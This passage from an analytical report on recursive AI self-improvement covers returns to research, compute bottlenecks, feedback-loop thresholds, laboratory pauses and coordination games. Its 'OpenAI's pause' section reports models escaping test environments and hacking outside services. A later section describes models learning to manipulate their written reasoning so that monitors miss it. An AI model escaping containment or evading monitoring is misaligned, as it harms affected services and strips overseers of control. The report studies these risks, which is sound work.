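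The timing fits this explanation well. The steeper trend began in October 2025, before Anthropic had the models that later transformed its staff's work, and a better research tool takes months to show up in a finished model. METR accepts that other factors helped start the acceleration but thinks that AI now sustains most of it. The trend has looked roughly straight since then, so AI's contribution would have had to grow at about the same rate as the original cause faded. This is possible but a bit of a coincidence. A straight trend doesn't by itself rule out growing help from AI, because the remaining problems also get harder.

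The acceleration could also be an artifact of the index. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated (the best models get nearly everything right), so a few hard tests now decide most of the score. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may also tune its models more heavily to its own benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's independent ones. But nostalgebraist finds the same late-2025 change in Epoch AI's ordinary index, so a quirk of Anthropic's version is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It is harder to rule out that both indices exaggerate progress on messier work.

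On the public evidence, Anthropic has probably sped up, but it is less certain that AI caused most of the speedup. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that the acceleration needs explaining even if AI contributed little. In that case, the same research effort must have produced more progress than people thought possible, which is also a reason to expect more from automated researchers later.

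### Data that would separate the explanations

The next models will help show whether progress has sped up, but not quickly. dprkay estimates the current trend at about 29 index points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. After three months, the index values predicted by the two rates would differ by only 3.5 points. dprkay found a gap about half that size between two unreleased models and the public models with the same dates, even though these seem to be different versions of the same underlying models. After a year, the predictions would differ by 14 points, which would be hard to attribute to noise.

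OpenAI's models are a useful comparison because the company has already had its gain from reasoning training, and its researchers now also rely heavily on AI agents. If help from agents drives progress, OpenAI's trend should steepen a second time. Nostalgebraist's explanation becomes much more convincing if the trend doesn't steepen again.

The most direct evidence is probably among what Anthropic redacted. Monthly estimates of the compute needed to reach a fixed score would separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs. Anthropic could publish them after about a year, when they would be less useful to competitors. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company has begun to publish AI's share of its research work and how it allocates compute. The compute data could show whether researchers simply had more chips for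 experiments. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion.

An experiment would measure AI's effect more cleanly than any of this. Anthropic could randomly assign some research teams an older model for three months and count which teams' improvements still worked in the next large training run. METR's small pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 did something similar for a single eight-hour task. The company would lose some progress, but it would learn how much of its speed it owes to AI. To test whether the trend steepened in late 2025 only because developers tuned models to familiar benchmarks, independent evaluators could write new tasks that no developer had seen and give them to both old and new models. If the trend still steepened, tuning couldn't be the reason.

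## Whether a closed loop would keep accelerating

Anthropic's recent speed-up came while people still chose the projects and judged the results. If AI took over that work too, the loop would close and research would speed up again. The longer-term effect is less obvious, because each improvement would give the laboratory more AI labour but also use up one of the easier ideas, making the next improvement harder. Progress would keep accelerating only if AI labour grew faster than the difficulty of finding new improvements.

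### The simplest model

In his 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson explained this race with a toy example. One AI researcher writes three papers in three months. The ideas in them double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can now run two AI researchers. The next doubling is harder. If it takes four papers, the two researchers finish in two months, and progress speeds up. If it takes eight, they need four months, and progress slows down. If it takes six, twice the effort of the previous doubling, the pace stays the same.

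To generalize this, let A be the level of the software. The total effort needed to reach it is:

cumulative effort ∝ A^(1/r)

Here r is the returns to research, the number of times the software doubles when cumulative effort doubles. Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last. AI supplies effort at a rate proportional to A, so the workforce doubles too. Dividing one by the other gives the length of each doubling compared with the one before:

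2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The workforce also grows during each doubling, but always by the same proportion, so the ratio doesn't change. In Davidson's example, four papers correspond to an r of about 2.4 and eight papers to about 0.7. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length compared with the last doubling | 0.71 times | the same | 2 times |
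| 1st doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5th doubling | 1.5 months | 6 months | 8 years |
| 10th doubling | 8 days | 6 months | 256 years |
| Total for ten doublings | 20 months | 5 years | about 510 years |

With r = 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 20.5 months, as in Chalmers' speed explosion. This can't literally happen, because the twentieth doubling would take about six hours, too short to train and test a frontier model. A given piece of thinking must also require some minimum amount of computation, and r has to fall as software approaches that minimum.

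The model also leaves out everything research needs besides AI labour and treats all improvements alike. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes gains that let the same chips run more AI researchers from gains that let AI do tasks that previously only people could do. If research requires every one of its tasks to be done, running more copies of an AI can't make up for a task that none of the copies can do.

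### Estimates of r

The most detailed estimate comes from the research organization Forethought. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts with Epoch AI's data on image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. It then adjusts this figure five times.

| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's figure for image recognition | 1.4 |
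| Efficient training also makes models more capable, not just cheaper | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and tools bring further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware, with its own easy gains | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The drop from 3 to 1.7 also rests on data. OpenAI had found that the compute needed for a fixed image-recognition score halved every 16 months, while Epoch AI's method gave nine months. Most of the other steps are judgement calls, and the result is sensitive to them. For the first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden multiplied by 2, a figure between the roughly 1.7 implied by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 implied by studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 as the multiplier would lower the final central estimate of r to about 1.0, at which progress would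 not accelerate, while using 2.5 would raise it to about 1.5.

Davidson and Houlden give r a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that r is above 1. They also add an exponent, p, to the simple model, so that each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. In the simple model p is 1, so doubling the labour doubles the pace. Their median estimate of p is 0.3, so doubling the number of AI researchers raises the pace by only 23%, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work and progress also depends on compute for experiments. With an r of 1.2 and a p of 0.3, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, so the acceleration is very mild.

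One of the model's two remaining guesses is how much faster software progress becomes when the loop first closes. Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each human researcher. The supply of labour grows 900-fold, but they estimate an initial speed-up of only 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.

The other guess is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which they put at 6 to 16 factors of ten. They start from human learning, which may take about a ten-thousandth as much computation as AI training, and then list ways to improve on the brain, such as better learning material and faster communication. They call the distance to these limits a massive remaining uncertainty.

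Their simulations give these chances:

| Amount of AI progress, at the recent pace | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years' worth of overall AI progress is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. The simulations hold compute fixed, and Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of recent progress, so three years' worth of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

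This speed comes mainly from the 900-fold increase in labour, and surprisingly little of it comes from continued acceleration. With every parameter at its median, their formula gives a first doubling of about 11 days, and the fastest later doubling takes about 10. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year, compared with four times at the recent pace. It would double 32 times if research kept its initial speed. The feedback loop therefore slows progress slightly over the first year in the median case, because r falls below 1 after about eight doublings. Only the more extreme outcomes, such as ten years of progress in one, need a high r and distant limits.

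### Whether labour can replace compute

The main objection to continued acceleration is that experiments need chips, and closing the loop doesn't supply any. Careful planning can make some experiments unnecessary, but AI researchers eventually have to try their ideas on large models.

Kwa's σ, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, applies here too: the higher it is, the more easily labour can replace compute. With equal weights on compute and labour, the standard formula is:

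research effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas function. The table shows how much research effort grows if labour increases and compute doesn't.

| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

If σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling, which in this example is twice the original level, so a closed loop would soon gain almost nothing from more AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden set σ to 1, which means more labour keeps helping, but with diminishing returns.

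In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from how laboratories divide their spending between labour and compute. If the two can easily replace each other, a laboratory should shift its spending sharply toward whichever becomes relatively cheaper. They collected wages, headcounts, chip prices and training compute for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. This gave 27 data points, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024.

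In one of two analyses of these data, they counted compute in raw operations. Operations had become much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories had bought far more of them per employee. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which means labour and compute replace each other easily.

In the other, they counted how many experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its main models. Models had grown faster than chips had become cheaper, so the price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages, yet laboratories had not replaced experiments with staff. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

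The two answers differ because they measure different things. A laboratory that buys a thousand times as many operations still can't run any more full-scale tests if its models have also grown a thousandfold. More efficient algorithms don't automatically help, because the laboratory usually uses them to train a stronger main model, and full-scale tests of that model need as much computing as before. If the laboratory instead kept its main model's abilities fixed, software that was ten times as efficient could let the same chips run ten times as many full-scale tests. However, lessons from that model might not apply to a stronger one.

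The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that a news report had given for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while the ratio implies 25%.

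The estimate of 2.58 is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other. That is still a fair summary. Whitfill adds that σ may change over time, so growth could be explosive for a while and then die down once σ drops below 1.

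### How compute changes r

Even if σ is 1, r can fall below the threshold of 1 when compute doesn't grow with labour. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute two thirds of the weight in research and labour one third. Doubling labour alone then produces only a third as many software doublings as doubling both would, which takes the effective r below 1.

Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller correction for fixed compute, from 4 to 3. If they had divided by three instead and left their other steps unchanged, their final r would have been about 0.5. In the simple model, each doubling takes twice as long as the last when r is 0.5.

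They defend the small correction by arguing that the most important experiments are close to frontier size. Laboratories haven't been able to run more of these as their compute grew, because the frontier grew too, so past progress can't have depended on running more of them. This is reasonable, but it gives more weight to Whitfill and Wu's finding that labour couldn't replace compute at all, because that finding came from counting near-frontier experiments.

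Algorithms may also have improved partly because compute grew. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for basic training improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms would help only if there were enough compute to use them, so with fixed chips, capability would reach a ceiling however good the algorithms became. But researchers may have found mainly large-scale improvements because they expected more chips and looked for ways to use them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for improvements that don't need more compute.

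### How fast compute is growing

In practice, the supply of chips won't stay fixed. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues use an older Epoch AI figure of 3.3-fold. They also cite Epoch AI's estimate that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If training runs kept growing at that rate while a laboratory's chip supply grew 2.5-fold a year, the number of near-frontier experiments the laboratory could run would fall by about half each year.

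Growing compute makes a loop with r below 1 much less likely to fizzle. Suppose the AI workforce is proportional to both software and chips. On a steady path, software grows r times as fast as total effort, measured in doublings per year, and effort grows as fast as software and chips combined. Solving for software gives:

growth of software = r / (1 − r) × growth of chips

With r = 0.5, software improves at the same rate as the supply of chips grows, doubling every nine months. With r = 0.8, it improves four times as fast, doubling about every ten weeks. The loop would settle at a steady pace rather than stop, and it would slow down only when chip production slowed.

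That steady pace might not be fast. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that algorithms have recently improved about threefold a year. After an initial burst, a fully closed loop with an r of 0.5 would settle at a slower rate of 2.5-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues multiply the threefold gain by 1.5-fold cheaper computing and 2.5-fold larger investment, and round the result down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute, the combined effect of more chips and better algorithms.

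AI could also speed up the growth in chips. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more compute to train even better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their theory but leave it out of their main calculation, partly because they expect it to be slower.

### A condition for runaway growth

The estimates so far assume that every improvement goes straight back into research. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, allows for improvements that arrive late or never arrive. He describes the loop with four quantities:

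- gain, which is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research;
- closure, the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment;
- frontier hardness, which is how much harder further progress becomes as capability rises;
- delay, the time before an improvement returns as faster research.

Improvements amplify themselves if this number is above 1:

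R = gain × closure / frontier hardness

Suppose a small improvement could make research 10% more productive, 60% of that gain reaches the next system, and the remaining problems become 5% harder. R is then 6/5, or 1.2, and the loop amplifies the improvement. If only 40% of the gain reached the next system, R would be 4/5, or 0.8, and the effect would shrink with each generation.

Closure in this sense can be high even with people in the loop, for example when a laboratory's staff quickly test and adopt good AI ideas. An autonomous system whose ideas mostly fail has low closure, so removing people could lower R if they had been catching the bad ideas.

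In the simplest model, R equals r. A 1% improvement in software supplies 1% more labour and makes the next improvement 1/r percent harder, and dividing the first percentage by the second gives r. Burtsev's version is more general because it lets the gain, the closure and the hardness change as AI advances.

The delay limits how quickly anyone would notice that R is above 1, though it doesn't affect whether it is. However fast the research is, an advantage can grow by at most a factor of R per delay. With an R of 1.2 and a delay of six months, a small lead would take almost two years to double, so a laboratory could pass an R of 1 and see nothing unusual for some time. Extra chips or staff can also make progress very fast even when R is below 1.

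Burtsev simulated several strengths of gain with a six-month delay. In his simulations, closure rises as AI improves, but hardness also rises and eventually brings R back below 1.

| Gain | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

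Burtsev chose the gains and the two thresholds for illustration, and he set the timescale so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, in line with older expert surveys. The dates therefore aren't forecasts, and the pattern is more useful. Raising the gain from 3 to 6 brings AGI only four and a half years sooner but cuts the time from AGI to superintelligence by more than three quarters, so the date of AGI is a poor guide to how soon superintelligence follows.

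In the row with a gain of 0.5, R never reaches 1, but superintelligence still arrives 22 years sooner than without feedback. In the other rows, R exceeds 1, but only temporarily. A new approach to AI could make progress easier again and start another burst.

Burtsev also shows that a whole industry can cross the threshold when no single laboratory has. Suppose each of three laboratories has an R of 0.7 on its own and gains another 0.2 from the progress of each of the other two. The combined figure is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1. Hanson expected the spread of innovations to stop any one project from getting far ahead. It might, but it could also push the group into self-amplifying growth.

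### Whether today's loop is above the threshold

Burtsev doesn't estimate the current value of R, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate using a closely related condition. In their version, the product of three numbers must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

Whether the loop would keep accelerating depends on whether the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the return to all research inputs together, including compute. It is set at 1 because algorithms and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the effect of better algorithms on capability, which is about 6.5 in units based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is how much each additional index point raises research productivity. For the product to exceed 1, this increase must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

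For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity over roughly that period, or 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop wasn't yet sustaining its own acceleration. Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold gain would mean less than 6% per point.

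But the threshold could be wrong too. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that, counting every stage of training, algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. Using that estimate in their condition, with the rest unchanged, lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which is below the 9% figure. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and they think the return is probably rising. They say that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

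They also raise the possibility of "growth spurts". AI might speed up only some of the algorithms that go into a model. If two necessary processes use equal amounts of compute, making one of them infinitely efficient only halves the total compute. Progress would surge while AI improved that process and then stall, unless AI could also improve the other.

### Training, chips and evaluation as delays

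A fixed delay in each doubling is enough to rule out an infinite explosion. Suppose that r = 2 and that each doubling also needs a month of training and testing that AI labour cannot shorten. Ten doublings would then take about 30 months instead of 20, and no doubling could take less than a month. But one doubling a month would still multiply software efficiency about 4,000-fold in a year.

Training time probably slows the loop less than this, because a laboratory can shorten its training runs. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. The chance of getting three years of progress in one year barely changed. On their rough median estimate, software must double about five times before the pace doubles once, so needing one extra doubling to halve training time slows the loop only slightly.

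Chip manufacture is harder to speed up, because factories, power supplies and data centres take years to build. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI, but the world has only twice the compute AGI needs when the software is ready, so supply must grow another 50-fold before anyone can run it. That would take almost 16 years at the growth rate he assumes, about 28% a year, or a little over four years at Epoch AI's rate of 2.5-fold a year.

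Evaluation could be the hardest delay to remove. Davidson and Houlden explicitly assume that development doesn't pause for people to understand new systems or check that they are safe. Even an automated laboratory would have to wait for tests on full-sized models. If it skipped them, it would accept more bad changes, which in Burtsev's terms would reduce closure.

Genewein and colleagues doubt that growth could keep accelerating indefinitely. They call sustained hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising as in the r = 2 case, a strong assumption. In finite systems, friction usually slows growth long before it becomes infinite, producing an S-shaped curve. They don't know where AI research would begin to level off, and they think progress under the current approach might hit its limits by the end of the decade or continue far beyond human level.

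Even if the acceleration fizzled out, the world could still have a great deal of AI labour. By one estimate, the compute cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year, even without further growth in investment. If this continued, a task that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and about $1,000 in ten.

### Measurements that could decide the matter

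The most useful number would be r for labour with compute held fixed. Estimating it requires knowing how fast algorithms are improving and how much labour and compute go into improving them. Published estimates of the rate of improvement range from threefold to tenfold a year, and moving from one end of that range to the other changes r by a factor of about two. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, along with a breakdown of their research spending into staff, experiments and running AI agents.

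The spending shares show roughly how much weight to give compute. If labour accounts for half of research effort and σ is about 1, the combined return to labour and compute must exceed 2 for the loop to accelerate with a fixed supply of chips. If labour accounts for a third, the combined return must exceed 3. If a laboratory published a combined return of 1 and a labour share of a third, that would be strong evidence against a software-only explosion.

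The best test of σ would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of AI labour and compute. The labour would have to vary by much more than tenfold. In the substitution table, a tenfold increase multiplies research effort by 1.8 to 4.3, depending on σ, and luck and differences in skill between teams could easily hide that variation. Going from ten times the labour to 100 times adds only about 9% if σ is 0.5, but triples the effort if σ is 1 and multiplies it by seven if σ is 2. AI agents make such an experiment feasible, since no laboratory could hire 100 times as many people for it. The teams' improvements would also have to work in a large model, because small-scale gains alone wouldn't show whether researchers can do without near-frontier experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress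 with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

A trial could also test the 15% threshold. In METR's pilot, people worked about 1.8 times as fast with Claude Fable 5 as with Claude Opus 4.6. A speed-up of that size across all research would exceed the threshold only if the two models were less than about four index points apart. Repeating the trial with each new model, on whole projects instead of a single script, would show whether the return per point was rising.

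If a loop did close, the most direct evidence of acceleration would be how long each successive doubling took on a fixed set of chips. With an r of 2 in the simple model, the doubling time would fall by 82% after five doublings, which would be hard to miss. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, it would fall by only 12%, which a laboratory might not be able to distinguish from noise.

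## Whether people would let the loop run without them

Even once AI can do all of the research, a laboratory might keep people involved because it doesn't trust the AI or because a government requires it to. The loop would then stay partly open. Estimates of how fast a closed loop would accelerate assume that a laboratory will let AI do all of the research once it can.

### Why people stay in the loop

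People do some steps because AI can't do them well. For example, when a researcher rescues a failing experiment, the agent would probably have failed alone. People keep control of other steps for safety. At OpenAI, staff decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems", and the company would presumably want people to decide even if a model could do so equally well.

This difference affects how abruptly the loop might close. As models improve, people will probably hand over, one at a time, the steps that AI couldn't do before. But a laboratory can drop a safety step in a day by changing a rule. If AI is 100 times as fast as people, and people still do only the last 5% of the work, reviewing things that AI could already review, then ending human review would raise the overall speed-up from about 17 times to about 100 times overnight, without any new model.

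Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company keeps a human step because its models can't do the work or because it is being cautious. According to the Associated Press' *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, which means it can do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of the other 74% Claude could lead if the company let it. A company also has reason to present a weakness as caution, which makes it seem responsible, or to understate what its models can do so that they seem less alarming. Even the company may not know why it still needs a human review, because the same review often both catches the model's mistakes and serves as a precaution, and nobody has tried leaving it out.

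How often reviewers reject an AI's changes is one clue to whether they are still needed. They probably are if they reject one change in five. At one in a thousand, the review may be insurance against a rare disaster, or people may be approving work they no longer understand. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore looks for evidence that human oversight is effective, and it keeps findings from self-improving systems separate from proposed safeguards that nobody has yet validated.

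### OpenAI's pause

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a software service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Until August 6, OpenAI used most of the reinforcement learning runs on Astra, its newest class of models, to test new safety and security measures.

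On August 7, early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led OpenAI to restrict it to more secure research environments. OpenAI's analysis, which covered only reinforcement learning, found that the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the next week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute in the analysis.

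| Share of the original compute | Before the restriction | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5% | 10.4% |
| Other models | 74.5% | 87.3% |
| Total | 100% | 97.7% |

The restriction cut Astra's compute by more than half, but total use fell by only about 2%. Total use fell sharply when the shared training service was shut down in July. Restricting one model evidently just shifts most of its chips to other uses, but a laboratory can interrupt its own development at short notice, at least while people still run it.

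Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* suggests that such limits may not slow the overall pace of development. That may be too pessimistic, because a week of experiments on older models could contribute much less to the next frontier model than a week on Astra would have. OpenAI's figures also cover only one week, and they count chips rather than discoveries.

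A bigger limitation is that the pause covered training, not the use of AI in research. Willison describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents stayed at roughly $150 to $165 into July, then rose to about $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff had gained access to Astra. Some of the increase could reflect a more expensive model. But if he is right, OpenAI's researchers came to rely on Astra just as the company was restricting its training. To interrupt a self-improvement loop, a laboratory would have to limit the use of its models in research as well as the training of new ones.

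The interruption was also fairly short. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold on August 18, when the company said it was slowing model development while it overhauled its systems (Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026)). According to Kahn, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra about four weeks after restricting it. Later in September, the company paused training again after another model escaped from a restricted environment (TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*).

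Both times, OpenAI stopped only after something had gone wrong. Stopping that late would be more dangerous in a faster loop. If AI progress were ten times as fast, a fault that took two weeks to notice could affect as much development as now takes 20 weeks.

### What the laboratories say they want

OpenAI says it doesn't know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it will slow down or stop if it can't make its systems safe enough. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says he thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

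One reason for Pachocki's concern is that OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. This method is becoming less reliable as models get better at manipulating their reasoning and can do more without writing it down. He expects limited confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress. If he is right, the steps that laboratories have humans do for safety could set the pace of research even after AI can do everything else.

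Pachocki also says that OpenAI has to pursue recursive self-improvement to stay at the frontier, and that the best argument for quickly training smarter models is the need to defend against other AI. Kahn calls this second argument circular, though it is only partly so, because somebody else could build dangerous AI whatever OpenAI does. But every laboratory can say the same about its rivals, and then none slows down. Pachocki warns against using the argument as an excuse for recklessness.

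Anthropic wants the world to be able to slow or pause frontier development. It expects that it would do so itself if the other leading developers did too, and if each could verify that the rest had stopped. Laboratories in several countries would have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that arms-control agreements took decades to build. It thinks a pause by one company would mostly change who is in the lead. This position is reasonable, but it requires little of Anthropic until somebody builds the means of verification.

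On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which 1,224 people had signed by the next day. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that they were asking for the ability to slow development, not for a pause.

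The statement had support from management. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, cites an early count in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. The signatories also want different things. One OpenAI employee opposed stopping, while another thought an indefinite ban might become necessary.

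Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, thought the statement understated the danger. He doubted that security measures and oversight could contain a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz replied that the wording had to be vague for so many prominent people to sign it.

In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote a letter calling on the laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing AI development (New York State Assembly, 2026). An OpenAI employee who signed the employees' statement had already noted that coordinating a slowdown could raise antitrust problems, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

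### When a rival faces the same choice

Axios describes the laboratories' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone might be safer if all of them slowed down, but a laboratory that slowed down alone would fall behind. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, also uses game theory to analyse whether to start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same choice, and argues that there are no clear frameworks yet for thinking about the likely outcomes. The choice could instead be a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Which game it is depends partly on how large the risk is and whether the risks add up when both sides start.

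Suppose that a laboratory that starts the loop alone gains 10 points and its rival loses 10. If both start it, the gain and loss cancel out for each laboratory. Starting the loop also creates a risk of disaster, which lowers each laboratory's expected score by the same amount.

| Expected harm to each laboratory | If a second start doubles the harm | If a second start adds no harm |
|---|---|---|
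| 4 points | Each starts, whatever the other does | Each starts, whatever the other does |
| 15 points | Each holds back, whatever the other does | Each holds back only if it expects the other to |

If the expected harm is 4, a laboratory gains 6 points by starting alone, and it also does better by starting if its rival already has. So both start, and both end up worse off than if neither had. If the expected harm is 15, starting alone loses 5 points, so neither wants to go first. But if one has already started and a second start adds no harm, the other loses 15 points by joining and 25 by staying out.

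Anthropic's proposal could work through verification alone if the laboratories are in a stag hunt, where each would want to stop once it knew that the others had. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would still want to continue, so a pause would also need penalties. Laboratories that disagree about the size of the risk may also differ in whether they would want to stop once the others had.

### Howard's objection

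The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objects that restraint can concentrate power. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had secretly limited how well Claude Fable 5 would help people develop frontier language models. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Howard complained that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for the same work. Willison reports that the company withdrew the policy after widespread outrage from researchers.

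Howard suggested the opposite rule, that the laboratory with the top-ranked model shouldn't use it for frontier research but everyone else should be able to. He argued that the frontier would then stand still by definition, but rivals could use the top model to overtake it, and the leader could continue with its second-best model. The lead would probably still change hands more often, leaving less power with any one company.

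Howard wants to open recursive self-improvement to as many people as possible, not slow it down. He argues that a leading company that favours a slowdown should slow its own work first. His objection also applies to a coordinated pause, which would preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began and give a lot of power to whoever enforced it.

### Where routine development ends

There is no agreed trigger for a pause. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, began working on this problem in August 2026 with an $875,000 grant and the Future of Life Institute as its partner (*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute is not neutral, since its president, Anthony Aguirre, has called fully autonomous self-improvement probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

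According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, recursive self-improvement will probably come through many compounding improvements instead of one breakthrough, so there may be no obvious moment to raise the alarm.

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the institute's Krystal Jackson discusses how to separate routine development from true self-improvement. Fixing a laboratory's website is clearly routine work for a model, while training a better successor that trains a better one in turn is clearly recursive improvement. Much of what frontier laboratories now do falls in between, because AI helps build its successor while people choose which changes to keep.

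Jackson also asks which configurations need stronger safeguards. This matters because a model may be fairly safe as a coding assistant but much riskier if it can launch training runs and approve the results. A threshold based only on the model's test scores would treat both cases alike. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, similarly sees the danger in a lack of human control rather than in crossing the self-improvement threshold itself.

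An article on the Chinese business site Huxiu proposes a more concrete scheme with five levels (虎嗅网, *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点*, 2026).

| Level | What AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary research assistance | No extra limits |
| 2 | Automatic improvement toward a fixed goal | Isolated runs, with records kept |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes its own structure | Limited resources and compulsory outside tests |
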